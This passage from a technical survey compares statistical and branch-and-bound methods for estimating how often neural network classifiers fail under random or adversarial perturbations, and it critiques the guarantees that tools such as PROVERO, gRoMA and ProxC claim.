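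Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on neighbourhoods of individual images. Their five largest networks classify ImageNet photographs and have 15 to 50 million hidden units. PROVERO finished within 2,000 seconds per image, while ERAN, a leading verifier at the time, timed out on all five networks. Verifiers have improved since, so that comparison is mainly of historical interest. On 33 smaller networks that read handwritten digits, with ε = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, PROVERO used about 80,000 samples per image, 687 times fewer than estimation.

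These figures overstate the tool's advantage. With those settings, a "yes" only rules out failure probabilities above 0.0011, eleven times the stated threshold. The estimation method is also a poor baseline for rare failures. A tester who draws 10,600 samples and answers "yes" if at most four fail gets both guarantees at δ = 0.01, using about an eighth of the samples PROVERO needs on average. The stepwise search is much more useful when ε is large and p is far from ε, as in the example with p = 0.3.

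### Fitting a safe set around the outputs

For a controller, the tester may want to know where the outputs lie as well as whether they are safe. *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) addresses both questions with scenario optimisation. Each output y has a safety level, a·y + b, which is negative if the output is unsafe. The tester chooses a family of shapes, such as balls or ellipsoids, and runs the network on n random inputs. An optimiser then finds a shape that contains all n outputs, balancing a small size against a high minimum safety level inside the shape. If that minimum is zero or more, the whole shape is safe, so a new output is at least as likely to be safe as it is to fall inside the shape.

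Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues give a sufficient sample size for problems of this kind:

n ≥ (e/(e − 1)) × (ln(1/δ) + d) / ε,

where e is about 2.718 and d is the number of quantities the optimiser can adjust. A ball in a space of ten outputs has eleven, ten for its centre and one for its radius, so it needs about 28,300 samples at ε = δ = 0.001. The method works for any network and any input distribution, but it can fail to certify a network that is safe enough. The smallest ball around a long, thin cloud of safe outputs may extend into the unsafe region, for example, which is why Anderson and Sojoudi optimise for safety and size together.

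### Reaching rare failures in stages

Very small failure probabilities need another approach. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use adaptive multilevel splitting, which replaces one rare event with a series of less rare ones. It requires a function s(x) that measures how close an input is to failing. For a classifier, s(x) is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the original class, so the input fails when s(x) is zero or more. The method has five steps:

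1. Draw N random inputs and compute s for each.
2. Set a level that the top tenth of them reach, or zero if that is lower.
3. Discard the inputs below the level, and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy through M small random steps, undoing any step that takes it below the level or outside the neighbourhood.
5. Go back to step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply together the fractions that survived.

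Suppose the sixth level is the first to reach zero. If a tenth of all random inputs reach the first level, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

With Webb and colleagues' settings of N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, refilling the sample five times takes 50 million runs of the network. If the samples at each level were independent, each fraction would have a relative error of about 3%, and their product would have one of about 7%. Plain sampling would need about 185 million runs for the same precision. For a rarer failure, with probability 10⁻¹², splitting takes twelve levels and 110 million runs, while plain sampling would need about 93 trillion runs for the same precision.

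Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had shown that 172 of the 500 properties have counterexamples and the other 328 hold. Splitting classified every property correctly, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs took about three minutes per property and missed the counterexamples to eight of them. They also applied splitting to an image classifier with about two million parameters. Its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two.

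If the property holds, s never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. That zero is an estimate with no δ, and Baluta and colleagues criticise the method for lacking this guarantee. The copies in step 4 start from a few survivors and may not spread out enough to represent all inputs above the level. When splitting finds a failure, though, the tester has a concrete counterexample.

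The method is no longer the most efficient of its kind. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 229 trained networks, cites more efficient estimators from 2023, but those need access to the network's internals.

### Random inputs, each with random perturbations

Webb and colleagues use splitting to estimate the failure probability around one image. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) extend this to a whole distribution by sampling at two levels. They draw inputs from a program that generates handwritten characters, then estimate each input's local failure probability, the share of random perturbations within radius r that change the network's decision. The resulting curve shows, for every tolerance τ, the fraction of inputs with a local failure probability of at most τ.

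Splitting every input would take too long, so the ACE algorithm uses a shortcut for most of them. It perturbs each input 200 times, records the function s defined above, and computes its mean μ and standard deviation σ. If s follows a normal distribution, the local failure probability is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds −μ/σ. We can expect this for small r because the network is nearly linear within the neighbourhood, so the change in s is a sum of many small contributions from separate pixels, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution.

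The approximation is most accurate near the mean, but rare failures lie far from it. A probability of 10⁻¹⁰ corresponds to 6.4 standard deviations, and 200 perturbations give no information about the distribution that far out. ACE therefore runs splitting on a few dozen of the inputs, fits a straight line relating the logarithms of the two estimates, and uses this line to correct the approximation for the rest.

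Li and colleagues repeated each experiment 30 times. The table gives the average percentage of inputs within each tolerance, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Method | Inputs | Time (s) | τ = 10⁻⁵ | τ = 10⁻¹⁰ | τ = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 | 7,357 | 96.7 ± 4.5 | No result | No result |
| Splitting only | 70 | 7,262 | 94.9 ± 2.7 | 87.6 ± 3.5 | 76.4 ± 4.7 |
| ACE, 60 split | 800 | 6,878 | 95.0 ± 0.4 | 86.4 ± 0.9 | 73.5 ± 2.8 |

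ACE covers more than eleven times as many inputs as splitting in slightly less time, and its results vary less. Li and colleagues take the smaller variation as evidence of accuracy because they consider all three methods unbiased. But a fitted line can introduce bias, and at τ = 10⁻¹⁵ ACE's average is 2.9 points below that of splitting, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. There was also no exact answer to compare with, so any errors that splitting and ACE share would go undetected.

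Li and colleagues present their method as a form of PAC verification, which guarantees an estimate within a stated error with probability 1 − δ. Hoeffding's inequality provides this guarantee for the error from sampling the inputs. For 800 inputs at δ = 0.01, the margin is 5.8 percentage points, provided that every local estimate falls on the correct side of τ. This margin does not account for errors in the normal approximation, the splitting or the fitted line.

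### gRoMA and its error margin

RoMA, the method of Levy and Katz, also relies on the normal distribution. It perturbs one image, usually 1,000 times, and each time records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong class. A statistical test checks whether these values look normally distributed. If they do, RoMA calculates how often they would exceed a threshold such as 60%. In one example, the wrong-class confidence had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, so about 4% of perturbations should exceed 0.6.

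Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had values that passed the normality test at first, so RoMA applies a power transformation to the others and tests again. It gave an answer for 82% of queries in one experiment and 90% in another, and reported failure on the rest. Passing the test means only that 1,000 values showed no clear departure from a normal distribution, and 1,000 values contain almost no information about events rarer than one in 1,000. Levy and Katz therefore overstate the result when they say that the test guarantees soundness.

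In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) use RoMA to score whole classes. Their tool draws images of one class, runs RoMA on those the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. The score is meant to be the probability that a random perturbation changes the network's confidence in the class by less than a set amount, 0.07 in their experiment. They used 100 images for each CIFAR-10 class, with r = 0.04, and each class took less than 21 minutes. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, for which they deliberately used pictures of a single type of airliner.

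The tool comes with an error margin of 5 percentage points. According to Levy and colleagues, the probability that the true score lies outside that margin is below 0.16% for ships and below 0.0005% for five other classes. They obtain these figures from Hoeffding's inequality, which for values between known limits A and B bounds the probability of an error of t or more by

2 exp(−2nt² / (B − A)²).

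Each image's score is a probability, so the only limits known in advance are 0 and 1. With n = 100 and t = 0.05, the formula gives 2 exp(−0.5), or 1.21, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. At δ = 0.01, a 5-point margin would take 1,060 images, and 100 images support a margin of only 16 points.

Levy and colleagues get much smaller figures by setting the limits five standard deviations above and below the average, assuming that the scores are normally distributed. They justify this assumption with the normality test from RoMA, but that test concerns the confidence values around one image, not how scores vary from image to image. Levy and Katz's results suggest that the scores are far from normal. In their earlier experiment, ships had an average score of 98.4% with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. If those scores were normal, about four in ten would exceed the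 maximum of 100%.

The error matters most if a class contains a small group of fragile images. Suppose 6% of its images score zero and the rest score close to 100%, so the true average is about 94%. A sample of 100 images includes none of the fragile images about once in 500 tries, and gRoMA would then report nearly 100% with a very small standard deviation. The claimed limit of 0.0005% allows an error that large only once in 200,000 tries. The gRoMA scores are useful estimates for comparing classes, but their guarantee depends on an assumption that the data contradict.

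*Bounding the Black Box* proposes RoMA and gRoMA as the basis for legal certificates. A public authority would set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs, and the tools would test whether a system complies. *Bounding the Black Box* reports that RoMA's estimates for small ACAS Xu networks came within 1% of exact values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. If 1% means one percentage point, the estimates are too coarse to check a limit of 0.001, let alone 10⁻⁹. According to the paper, the method's main limitation is its normality assumption, which does not hold for every kind of input.

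### Random noise and attacks

Even an exact local failure probability is a poor guide to what an attacker could do. Suppose a linear classifier takes images with 3,072 colour values, all of which affect the decision equally. Let r be the largest change permitted to each value, and let one unit be the effect of changing a single value by r. An attacker who changes every value by r in the harmful direction reduces the predicted class's lead by 3,072 units. Uniform random noise of radius r mostly cancels out, so it changes the lead with a standard deviation of only 32 units. If the lead is 320 units, noise changes the predicted class with a probability of about 10⁻²³, but an attacker can change it by moving every value by little more than a tenth of r.

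Real networks behave similarly. Zhang and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 in several ways, including adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training examples. They measured each version's accuracy under uniform noise of radius 0.03 and under a 20-step projected gradient descent attack.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct under noise | Images unaffected by at least 99% of noise | Correct under attack |
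|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 89.82% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 94.90% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 98.01% | 49.46% |

The two noise columns count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. For nine in ten of those, the standard network remains correct under at least 99% of random perturbations, yet the attack succeeds on every image. Training with noise improves the noise results but barely improves resistance to the attack. Adversarial training improves both but lowers ordinary accuracy by eleven points.

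Baluta and colleagues found that the two kinds of robustness are still related. For each image, they compared the largest radius at which PROVERO certified a low failure probability with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. The average correlation across images was 0.86. A tester could therefore use random sampling to guess which images are easier to attack, but not to conclude that an attack would fail.

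Levy and Katz accept this restriction and limit their method to accidental disturbances, such as scratches on a lens or communication faults. The result depends on how well the chosen noise represents them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests at radius 0.1, the standard network kept 62% of its correct answers under uniform noise and 44% under Gaussian noise. Neither kind of noise resembles a scratch, which changes a group of neighbouring pixels together. Webb and colleagues concede that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are when there is an effective adversary.

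## The case for sampling inputs and checking the neighbourhood of each

An attacker who can alter an input often cannot choose which input arrives. Someone who tampers with a camera feed, for example, can change every frame slightly, but what the frame shows still depends on what is in front of the camera. The hybrid method therefore draws inputs at random and runs a local check for the worst possible change within radius r of each one. The failure probability is then the probability that a random input has a counterexample within r.

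Checking the neighbourhood of each input is a much stricter test than adding random noise. Zhang and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network withstood most random noise but never the attack they used, so it would fail on the first image if that attack were the local check.

### Earlier combinations of proof and sampling

The algorithm in *Robustness of Neural Networks* uses the two tools in the opposite order, using proof first to decide where to sample. It estimates how often two close inputs get outputs that differ by more than k times the distance between the inputs. It joins two copies of the network, as in self-composition, and works backwards through the layers from the outputs that violate this limit. This gives a set of polyhedra (regions with flat sides) that together contain every violating pair of inputs, so pairs outside them need no further testing.

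The polyhedra also contain harmless pairs, because the backward calculation is approximate and tends to include too much rather than too little. The algorithm therefore samples inside each polyhedron and weights every sample by how likely the input distribution is to produce it. This is called importance sampling. Suppose the polyhedra have a total probability of 10⁻⁴ and real violations make up a tenth of that. Plain sampling would find a violation about once in 100,000 draws, while sampling inside the polyhedra could find one about once in ten.

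The algorithm adds up the estimates and compares the total with ε, without a δ to account for sampling error. The definition also covers only pairs of inputs within distance r, so the tester has to divide the total by the probability that two random inputs are that close. The published description does not mention this division, which greatly changes the result if close pairs are rare.

Schumacher and Huber (2024), in *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models*, bound the probability of robustness when both the input and the perturbation are random. The bounds apply to any classification or regression model. They can be computed from samples alone or with an existing method that checks one point at a time, and Schumacher and Huber prove that the error becomes arbitrarily small with enough data. Because the perturbation is random, the bounds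 do not cover an attacker who chooses it.

Some researchers who favour proofs reject all such methods. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) objects that checking the neighbourhoods of sampled inputs gives no deterministic guarantee. Blohm and colleagues accept this limit and aim to bound the probability of encountering a counterexample. They work out how large the sample must be if the tester wants to choose the claim after seeing the results.

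### Radius and confidence

The robust radius r(x) is the distance from an input x to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* studies a closely related quantity, the largest perturbation for which the predicted class provably remains correct, and how it varies across a network's inputs. Blohm and colleagues also record the confidence score κ(x). They expect confident predictions to be more robust, because overturning them requires a larger change in the scores.

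A claim (r, κ₀) is that every input x with κ(x) ≥ κ₀ has r(x) ≥ r. This is the asymmetric definition of Athavale and colleagues, except in how it treats ties. The relaxed version allows exceptions if they are improbable.

Each input can be plotted as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and robust radius on the vertical axis. An image of 3,072 colour values and an aircraft encounter described by five numbers each become a single point. The counterexamples to the claim (0.02, 0.9) are the points with confidence of at least 0.9 and a robust radius below 0.02. They lie in the quadrant to the right of and below the corner at (0.9, 0.02). Every other claim has a quadrant of the same shape with a different corner.

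A tester who fixes one claim in advance can use the zero-failure rule. Usually, though, nobody knows beforehand what radius a network can achieve, so the tester wants to look at the sample first and then report the strongest claims that have no counterexample in it. Because there are infinitely many claims to choose from, some might have no counterexample in the sample only by luck.

### VC dimension and ε-nets

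The solution is an ε-net for the quadrants, which is a sample with at least one point in every quadrant whose probability is at least ε. Any quadrant that contains no sampled point then has probability below ε, no matter when or why the tester chose that quadrant.

An ε-net can exist only if the family of sets is not too rich. If the family included every possible set, it would include the set of all inputs outside the sample, which has probability 1 under a continuous distribution but contains no sampled input.

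The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how rich a family of sets is. A family shatters a group of points if, for every subset of the group, some set in the family contains the points in that subset and none of the others. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the family can shatter.

The VC dimension of the quadrants is 2. Suppose point A has low confidence and a small robust radius, and point B has high confidence and a large robust radius. A quadrant with its upper edge between them contains only A, one with its left edge between them contains only B, and other quadrants contain both or neither. Quadrants can't pick out every subset of three points. Let L be the point with the lowest confidence and H the one with the largest robust radius. Any quadrant that contains both L and H also contains the third point, so no quadrant selects just those two. If L and H are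 the same point, any quadrant that contains it contains all three.

Blohm and colleagues take the sample size from a textbook theorem. For a family with VC dimension d, an independent sample of size s is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

s ≥ 2/(ε ln 2) × [ln(1/δ) + d ln(2s) − ln(1 − exp(−εs/8))].

Since s appears on both sides of the equation, they solve for it numerically. The formula does not include the input dimension, number of classes or network size, because the quadrants lie in the same two-dimensional plane for every classifier.

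The proof uses a hypothetical second sample of the same size, s. Suppose the first sample misses some quadrant of probability at least ε. The expected number of points from the second sample in that quadrant is at least εs, and the actual number is at least εs/2 with probability at least 1 − exp(−εs/8). If the 2s points are pooled and split at random into two halves, any given subset of at least εs/2 points falls entirely in the second half with probability at most 2^(−εs/2). There are infinitely many quadrants, but they pick out at most about (2s)ᵈ different subsets of the 2s points. The union bound over those subsets, divided by 1 − exp(−εs/8), gives the theorem.

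### The price of choosing afterwards

With ε = 10⁻⁴, δ = 0.005 and d = 2, the theorem requires 989,534 samples. The zero-failure rule needs about 53,000 for one claim fixed in advance, so allowing a choice of claim multiplies the number of samples by nearly 19. In the square brackets, the number of possible selections contributes 29.0 and ln(1/δ) contributes only 5.3. The factor 2/ln 2, about 2.9, comes from the argument with two samples.

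Many of these extra samples are unnecessary, because quadrants have more structure than the general theorem uses. For a fixed κ₀, the quadrants for different radii are nested. If a sample misses any quadrant of probability at least ε, it also misses the smallest such quadrant, so the zero-failure rule covers every radius and 53,000 samples are enough. To cover 100 confidence thresholds fixed in advance, a tester can use the union bound and divide δ by 100, which raises the requirement to about 99,000 samples.

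A finer version of the argument covers thresholds chosen afterwards. It places 200,000 thresholds so that a random input's confidence falls strictly between two neighbouring ones with probability at most ε/20. Any quadrant of probability ε then contains another that starts at one of these thresholds and has probability at least 0.95ε. Applying the union bound to the smallest such quadrant at each threshold shows that about 184,000 samples are enough for all claims at once, less than a fifth of the number Blohm and colleagues used. The tester doesn't need to know where the 200,000 thresholds are, because they appear only in the proof.

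The general theorem is easier to extend. Blohm and colleagues plan to add other properties of an input, such as its predicted class. The ε-net theorem would still apply, using the larger family's VC dimension.

### From a joint to a conditional probability

An ε-net bounds the probability that an input is both confident and fragile. This joint probability can be small for an uninteresting reason. If only one input in 20,000 reaches a confidence of 0.999, the joint probability at that threshold is at most 0.00005, even if every one of those inputs is fragile. Someone relying on a confident answer needs the conditional probability, the share of confident inputs that are fragile:

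P(r(X) < r, given that κ(X) ≥ κ₀) = P(r(X) < r and κ(X) ≥ κ₀) / P(κ(X) ≥ κ₀).

If the probability that an input is both confident and fragile is below ε, and the probability that it is confident is at least p_min, then the probability that a confident input is fragile is below ε/p_min. For ε = 10⁻⁴ and p_min = 0.01, we should expect fewer than 100 of a million inputs to be both confident and fragile, and at least 10,000 to be confident. The bound for confident inputs is therefore 1%, which is 100 times weaker than the original guarantee of one in 10,000.

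The tester doesn't know the denominator and has to bound it from the same sample. Blohm and colleagues sort the sampled confidence scores and find the highest score, κ_max, for which they can state that at least a share p_min of all inputs lies above it. They leave a margin for sampling error. With 989,534 samples, p_min = 0.01 and an error probability of 0.005, about 13,100 of the sampled scores must lie above κ_max, or 1.3% of the sample. They then combine the two statements, each of which fails with probability at most δ/2:

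*With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every r and every κ₀ up to κ_max. If no sampled input has κ(x) ≥ κ₀ and r(x) < r, then fewer than a fraction ε/p_min of the inputs with κ(X) ≥ κ₀ have a robust radius below r.*

They call a classifier that passes "probably approximately globally robust". "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to the exceptions.

The theorem applies the same p_min at every threshold, although many more inputs exceed a low threshold than a high one. If at least 40% of inputs exceed a threshold κ₀, the joint bound of 10⁻⁴ implies a conditional bound of 0.025% for those inputs. A tester interested in moderate confidence can therefore choose a larger p_min and get a much better guarantee from the same sample. Above κ_max only the joint bound remains, so the guarantee is weakest for the high-confidence predictions that a user might trust most.

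### The lower-bound curve

A single curve, M(κ₀), shows the results for all claims. For each κ₀ up to κ_max, M(κ₀) is the smallest robust radius among the sampled inputs with confidence of at least κ₀. This is the largest radius for which the sample contains no counterexample. Raising κ₀ can only remove inputs, so the curve is a step function that never decreases.

Suppose, for illustration, that a sample contains just five inputs:

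| Confidence κ(x) | Robust radius r(x) |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 |

M is 0.01 for thresholds up to 0.6, then 0.02 up to 0.8, then 0.04 up to 0.95. The inputs at 0.7 and 0.9 don't affect M, because for each of them the sample contains a more confident input that is more fragile.

The theorem at κ₀ = 0.9 bounds the share of failures among all inputs with confidence of 0.9 or more. Those failures could all be at exactly 0.9, so M(0.9) is not a guaranteed radius for a new input with confidence 0.9. To bound how often the curve gives a false radius, Blohm and colleagues consider the whole area under it. In the example, three quadrants cover this area, one for each step, and each has a probability below ε. By the union bound, a random input falls below the curve with probability less than 3ε. In general the bound is |M|ε, where |M|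 is the number of steps.

A tester can reduce the number of steps by rounding radii down. With ε = 10⁻⁴, a curve of 60 steps has a bound of 0.6%. Rounding every radius down to one of ten values would lower the bound to 0.1%, but would make the radii slightly smaller.

The curve is also more cautious than its bound requires. One fragile input among 989,534 lowers the curve at every threshold up to that input's confidence. If a quadrant had a probability of 10⁻⁴, about 99 sampled inputs should fall in it. A tester who fixed one claim in advance could therefore find as many as 70 counterexamples in the same sample and still state that the joint probability is below 10⁻⁴ at δ = 0.005. For a network with a few very fragile inputs, the zero-failure curve may be close to zero even though a much larger radius would meet the stated ε.

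### Experiments on 40 networks

Blohm and colleagues tested the method on four network designs. Two classify handwritten MNIST digits: a small fully connected network with 39,000 parameters and a convolutional network, ConvBig, with 1.7 million. ResNet20, with 272,000 parameters, and VGG11, with 9.5 million, classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained ten networks of each design, five in the standard way and five with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. They used 80% of the training images to train each network and took the sample for the guarantee from the remaining 20%. They added Gaussian noise to produce enough inputs, so the sample only approximates independent draws from the real distribution.

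They used two local checks. One is a projected gradient descent attack that takes up to 500 very small steps and records the distance to the first counterexample it finds. The other uses auto_LiRPA, a bound propagation tool, and a binary search to find the largest radius at which it can prove robustness. Because proofs take longer, they relaxed the parameters for auto_LiRPA to ε = 0.0025 and p_min = 0.05, which reduced the sample to 31,635 images and raised the conditional bound from 1% to 5%. The exact solver Marabou was too slow for repeated experiments, so they used it only for an illustration with about 21,000 samples.

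After building each curve, they computed robust radii for 10,000 test images used in neither the training nor the sample. For every κ₀ up to κ_max, they measured the share of test images above κ₀ that had a radius below M(κ₀). The table gives the largest share in any run and the number of runs that met all their criteria.

| Network, training | Local check | Worst share (limit) | Steps in curve | Consistent runs | Minutes per run |
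|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST, standard | auto_LiRPA | 0% (5%) | 13–15 | 25 of 25 | 8.3 |
| Small MNIST, TRADES | auto_LiRPA | 0.13% (5%) | 6–9 | 25 of 25 | 8.3 |
| ConvBig, standard | auto_LiRPA | 0% (5%) | 5 | 15 of 15 | 245 |
| ConvBig, TRADES | auto_LiRPA | 0.34% (5%) | 3–4 | 13 of 15 | 246 |
| Small MNIST, standard | Attack | 0.02% (1%) | 38–46 | 25 of 25 | 0.2 |
| Small MNIST, TRADES | Attack | 1.65% (1%) | 14–22 | 19 of 25 | 0.3 |
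| ResNet20, standard | Attack | 0.14% (1%) | 3 | 17 of 25 | 4.5 |
| ResNet20, TRADES | Attack | 0.15% (1%) | 24–42 | 25 of 25 | 133 |
| VGG11, standard | Attack | 0% (1%) | 4–5 | 25 of 25 | 39 |
| VGG11, TRADES | Attack | 1.70% (1%) | 26–60 | 22 of 25 | 308 |

Of the 230 runs, 211 were consistent with the guarantee. The method ran on one desktop computer and handled networks far larger than those for which TwoSafe or VHAGaR could prove a property over the whole input space. VGG11 took about five hours at most.

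Almost all of that time goes into the local checks. On the small MNIST network, the attack processed 31 times as many images as auto_LiRPA in about a fortieth of the time, making it roughly a thousand times faster per image. Checking 989,534 images on ConvBig with auto_LiRPA at the measured speed would take more than five days. However, an attack can overestimate a robust radius.

### The runs that broke the bound

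Of the 19 inconsistent runs, 11 used networks with TRADES training and the other eight used the standard ResNet20. Blohm and colleagues trace five of the six inconsistent runs on the small MNIST network to a single split of the data, and suggest that the noisy images from that split may differ from the real distribution. They report a similar pattern for ResNet20. Without these two groups of 25 runs each, five of the remaining 180 runs are inconsistent, or 2.8%, which they consider close to δ = 1%. But leaving out the groups with the most inconsistent runs is bound to lower the rate, which is 8.3% over all runs.

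Two of the remaining five violations result from applying the wrong limit. Blohm and colleagues also counted how many test images fell below each curve and compared the count with the |M|ε bound. For 10,000 test images and ε = 0.0025, that bound allows an average of 25 images per step, but they applied a limit of ten. The two ConvBig runs had at most 44 images below a curve of at least three steps, well under the 75 that the theorem permits. With the correct limit, 213 of the 230 runs are consistent.

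Some of the other 17 may be due to chance in the test set. For the standard ResNet20, the curve has three steps, so the bound allows an average of three test images below the curve. A network exactly at the bound would have four or more about a third of the time. The worst run had eight, which would happen only about once in 80 tries. If the test images have confidence scores like those in the sample, only about 130 of them lie above κ_max, so two fragile images among them are enough to exceed the 1% limit. The worst share for the small MNIST network, 1.65%, matches two fragile images out of 121.

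The same scarcity of test images makes the 211 successes weaker evidence than they appear. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the bound amounts to one test image per step, and a sample of 10,000 is too small to reliably distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ from one twice as large. The experiments show that the curves describe new images well, but they can't confirm the value of ε, which depends on the theorem and its assumptions. Another theorem by Blohm and colleagues weakens the guarantee by a stated amount when the sampling distribution differs from the real one.

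### Confidence before and after an attack

The claim (r, κ₀) concerns the network's confidence on an input before anyone alters it, but a system in use receives only the altered input. This makes no difference if the claim is proved for every input, because the proof then applies whether the confident input is the original or the altered one. A probabilistic guarantee can't be applied to the altered input in the same way, because that input is not drawn from the input distribution.

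For example, the attack described earlier, which turns a 60% "cat" into a 95% "dog", defeats a system with an 80% cut-off. The original photograph is not a counterexample to a claim at κ₀ = 0.8, because its confidence is below 0.8, and the altered image has practically no chance of appearing in the sample. A network could therefore pass the hybrid test at κ₀ = 0.8 even if an attacker could do this to every uncertain photograph. To exclude such attacks, the tester has to use a claim that covers originals of every confidence, and M is smallest for such a claim.

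Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, present ProxC, a method that decides whether to approve each input as the system receives it. The error that matters in this situation is approving an input whose class an attacker has changed. ProxC limits the probability of this error, whatever the model's confidence on the original input.

ProxC builds on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. If a share p of the copies gets the winning class, then for any input within Euclidean distance r the share is at least

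Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If this exceeds 1/2, no change of size r can alter the vote. The certificate works on any network, but estimating p typically takes about 2,000 runs of the network per input.

Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of those runs with a cheap test, such as whether the confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a cut-off λ. They compute the expensive certificate only for a small sample of n clean inputs, which shows where the cheap test might approve a prediction that an attacker could change. They then choose the lowest λ for which

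(1 + number of possible false approvals) / (n + 1)

stays below a limit. To keep the rate at most 5% under attack, the limit on the clean sample has to be lower. The smoothing formula with p = 0.05, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5 gives 2.7%.

At these settings on ImageNet, full smoothing certified 70.1% of images and the faster test certified 56.1%, with an error rate of 2.3%. The faster test cut the certification step from 1,950 runs to one, and the total, including the runs that determine the predicted class, from 2,000 to 51. When Zargarbashi and colleagues used full smoothing only for images that the faster test rejected, they certified 72.4% with an average of 829 runs.

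The 5% limit is again a joint probability, so if the system approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of the approved ones could be wrong. The limit is an average over both possible samples and future inputs, so the rate for the particular sample a tester drew can exceed 5%. In the guarantee of Blohm and colleagues, δ limits how often an unlucky sample leads to a false bound, but this requires many more local checks.

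## The case for splitting the input space and adding up the safe parts

A random sample can be unrepresentative, so every guarantee based on sampling has some probability δ of being wrong. A tester can avoid this error by dividing the whole input space into cells, running a verifier on each, and adding up the probabilities of the cells where the property provably holds. The cells must leave no gaps, as in a proof for every input, but the property need not hold in all of them. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, argue that high-risk applications need bounds of this kind, which are certain, rather than bounds that hold only with statistical confidence.

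The cells also show where failures can occur. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) suggest using this information to retrain the network or block unsafe actions. A deployed system could look up the cell containing its current input. If that cell is safe, the property is certain to hold; otherwise, the system can hand over to a backup.

### Enclosing the probability

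The verifier sorts the cells into safe, unsafe and undecided. In a safe cell the property holds for every input, and in an unsafe cell it fails for every input. The cells may share edges, which have zero probability under a continuous distribution, but they must not otherwise overlap. It follows that

P(safe cells) ≤ P(property holds) ≤ 1 − P(unsafe cells).

The gap between the two limits is the total probability of the undecided cells, so the tester narrows it by splitting those cells and checking the smaller ones.

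Consider a network with two inputs and one ReLU,

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

where the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the output is safe if y is at most 0.4. Raising either input never lowers y, so the smallest y in a cell is at its lower-left corner and the largest is at its upper-right corner. The first round cuts the square into quarters. In the lower-left quarter, y is always 0, so that quarter is safe. In the lower-right quarter, y ranges from 0 to 0.5, so it remains undecided, as do the other two. Each later round cuts every undecided cell into four.

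| Round | New cells | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of side 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 to 1 |
| 2 | 12 of side 1/4 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.625 to 0.938 |
| 3 | 20 of side 1/8 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 0.766 to 0.906 |

The true probability is 0.82. If the input distribution changes, the tester can keep the same cells and recalculate only their probabilities. For example, if small inputs are more likely, with density 2(1 − x) for each input, the cells from round 3 give an interval from 0.962 to 0.994.

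The undecided cells lie along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, which is a line in this example. Halving the side of the cells roughly doubles the number that the line crosses, and each has a quarter of the area, so the interval becomes half as wide. With d inputs, halving the width in this way can take 2ᵈ⁻¹ times as many cells, which is 16 times as many for five inputs and 256 times as many for nine. A boundary that depends on only a few inputs needs fewer cells if the verifier splits along those inputs.

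### Branch and bound on the inputs

PV, a tool by Boetius and colleagues, keeps a list of undecided cells and repeatedly takes a batch of those with the largest probabilities. It bounds the network's output on each cell using CROWN, updates the two limits, and splits each cell that is still undecided in half along one input. To choose that input, it tries each one with a quick interval calculation and picks the one that gives the best bounds. The limits are valid at every stage, so the tester can stop as soon as the interval between them is narrow enough.

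Boetius and colleagues prove that the interval shrinks to the true probability if the boundary has zero probability. The proof requires a rule that eventually splits every input, for example by halving the longest side every few rounds. The rule they used in their experiments does not guarantee this, but they report that a version with the extra splits performs about as well.

PV needs a formula for the probability that an input falls in a given box. Such a formula exists for independent inputs and for many mixtures and Bayesian networks, which describe how inputs depend on one another. For correlated Gaussian inputs, PV adds a linear layer that produces them from independent ones. A distribution known only through examples, such as a collection of photographs, has no such formula.

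PV can also verify statements that combine several probabilities. One fairness criterion requires the approval rate for a disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the rate for an advantaged group. If PV bounds the first rate between 0.42 and 0.45 and the second between 0.48 and 0.50, their ratio is at least 0.42/0.50, or 0.84, so the criterion holds. On a set of small fairness problems, PV took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for FairSquare, an earlier tool which chooses its cells with a more computationally intensive solver.

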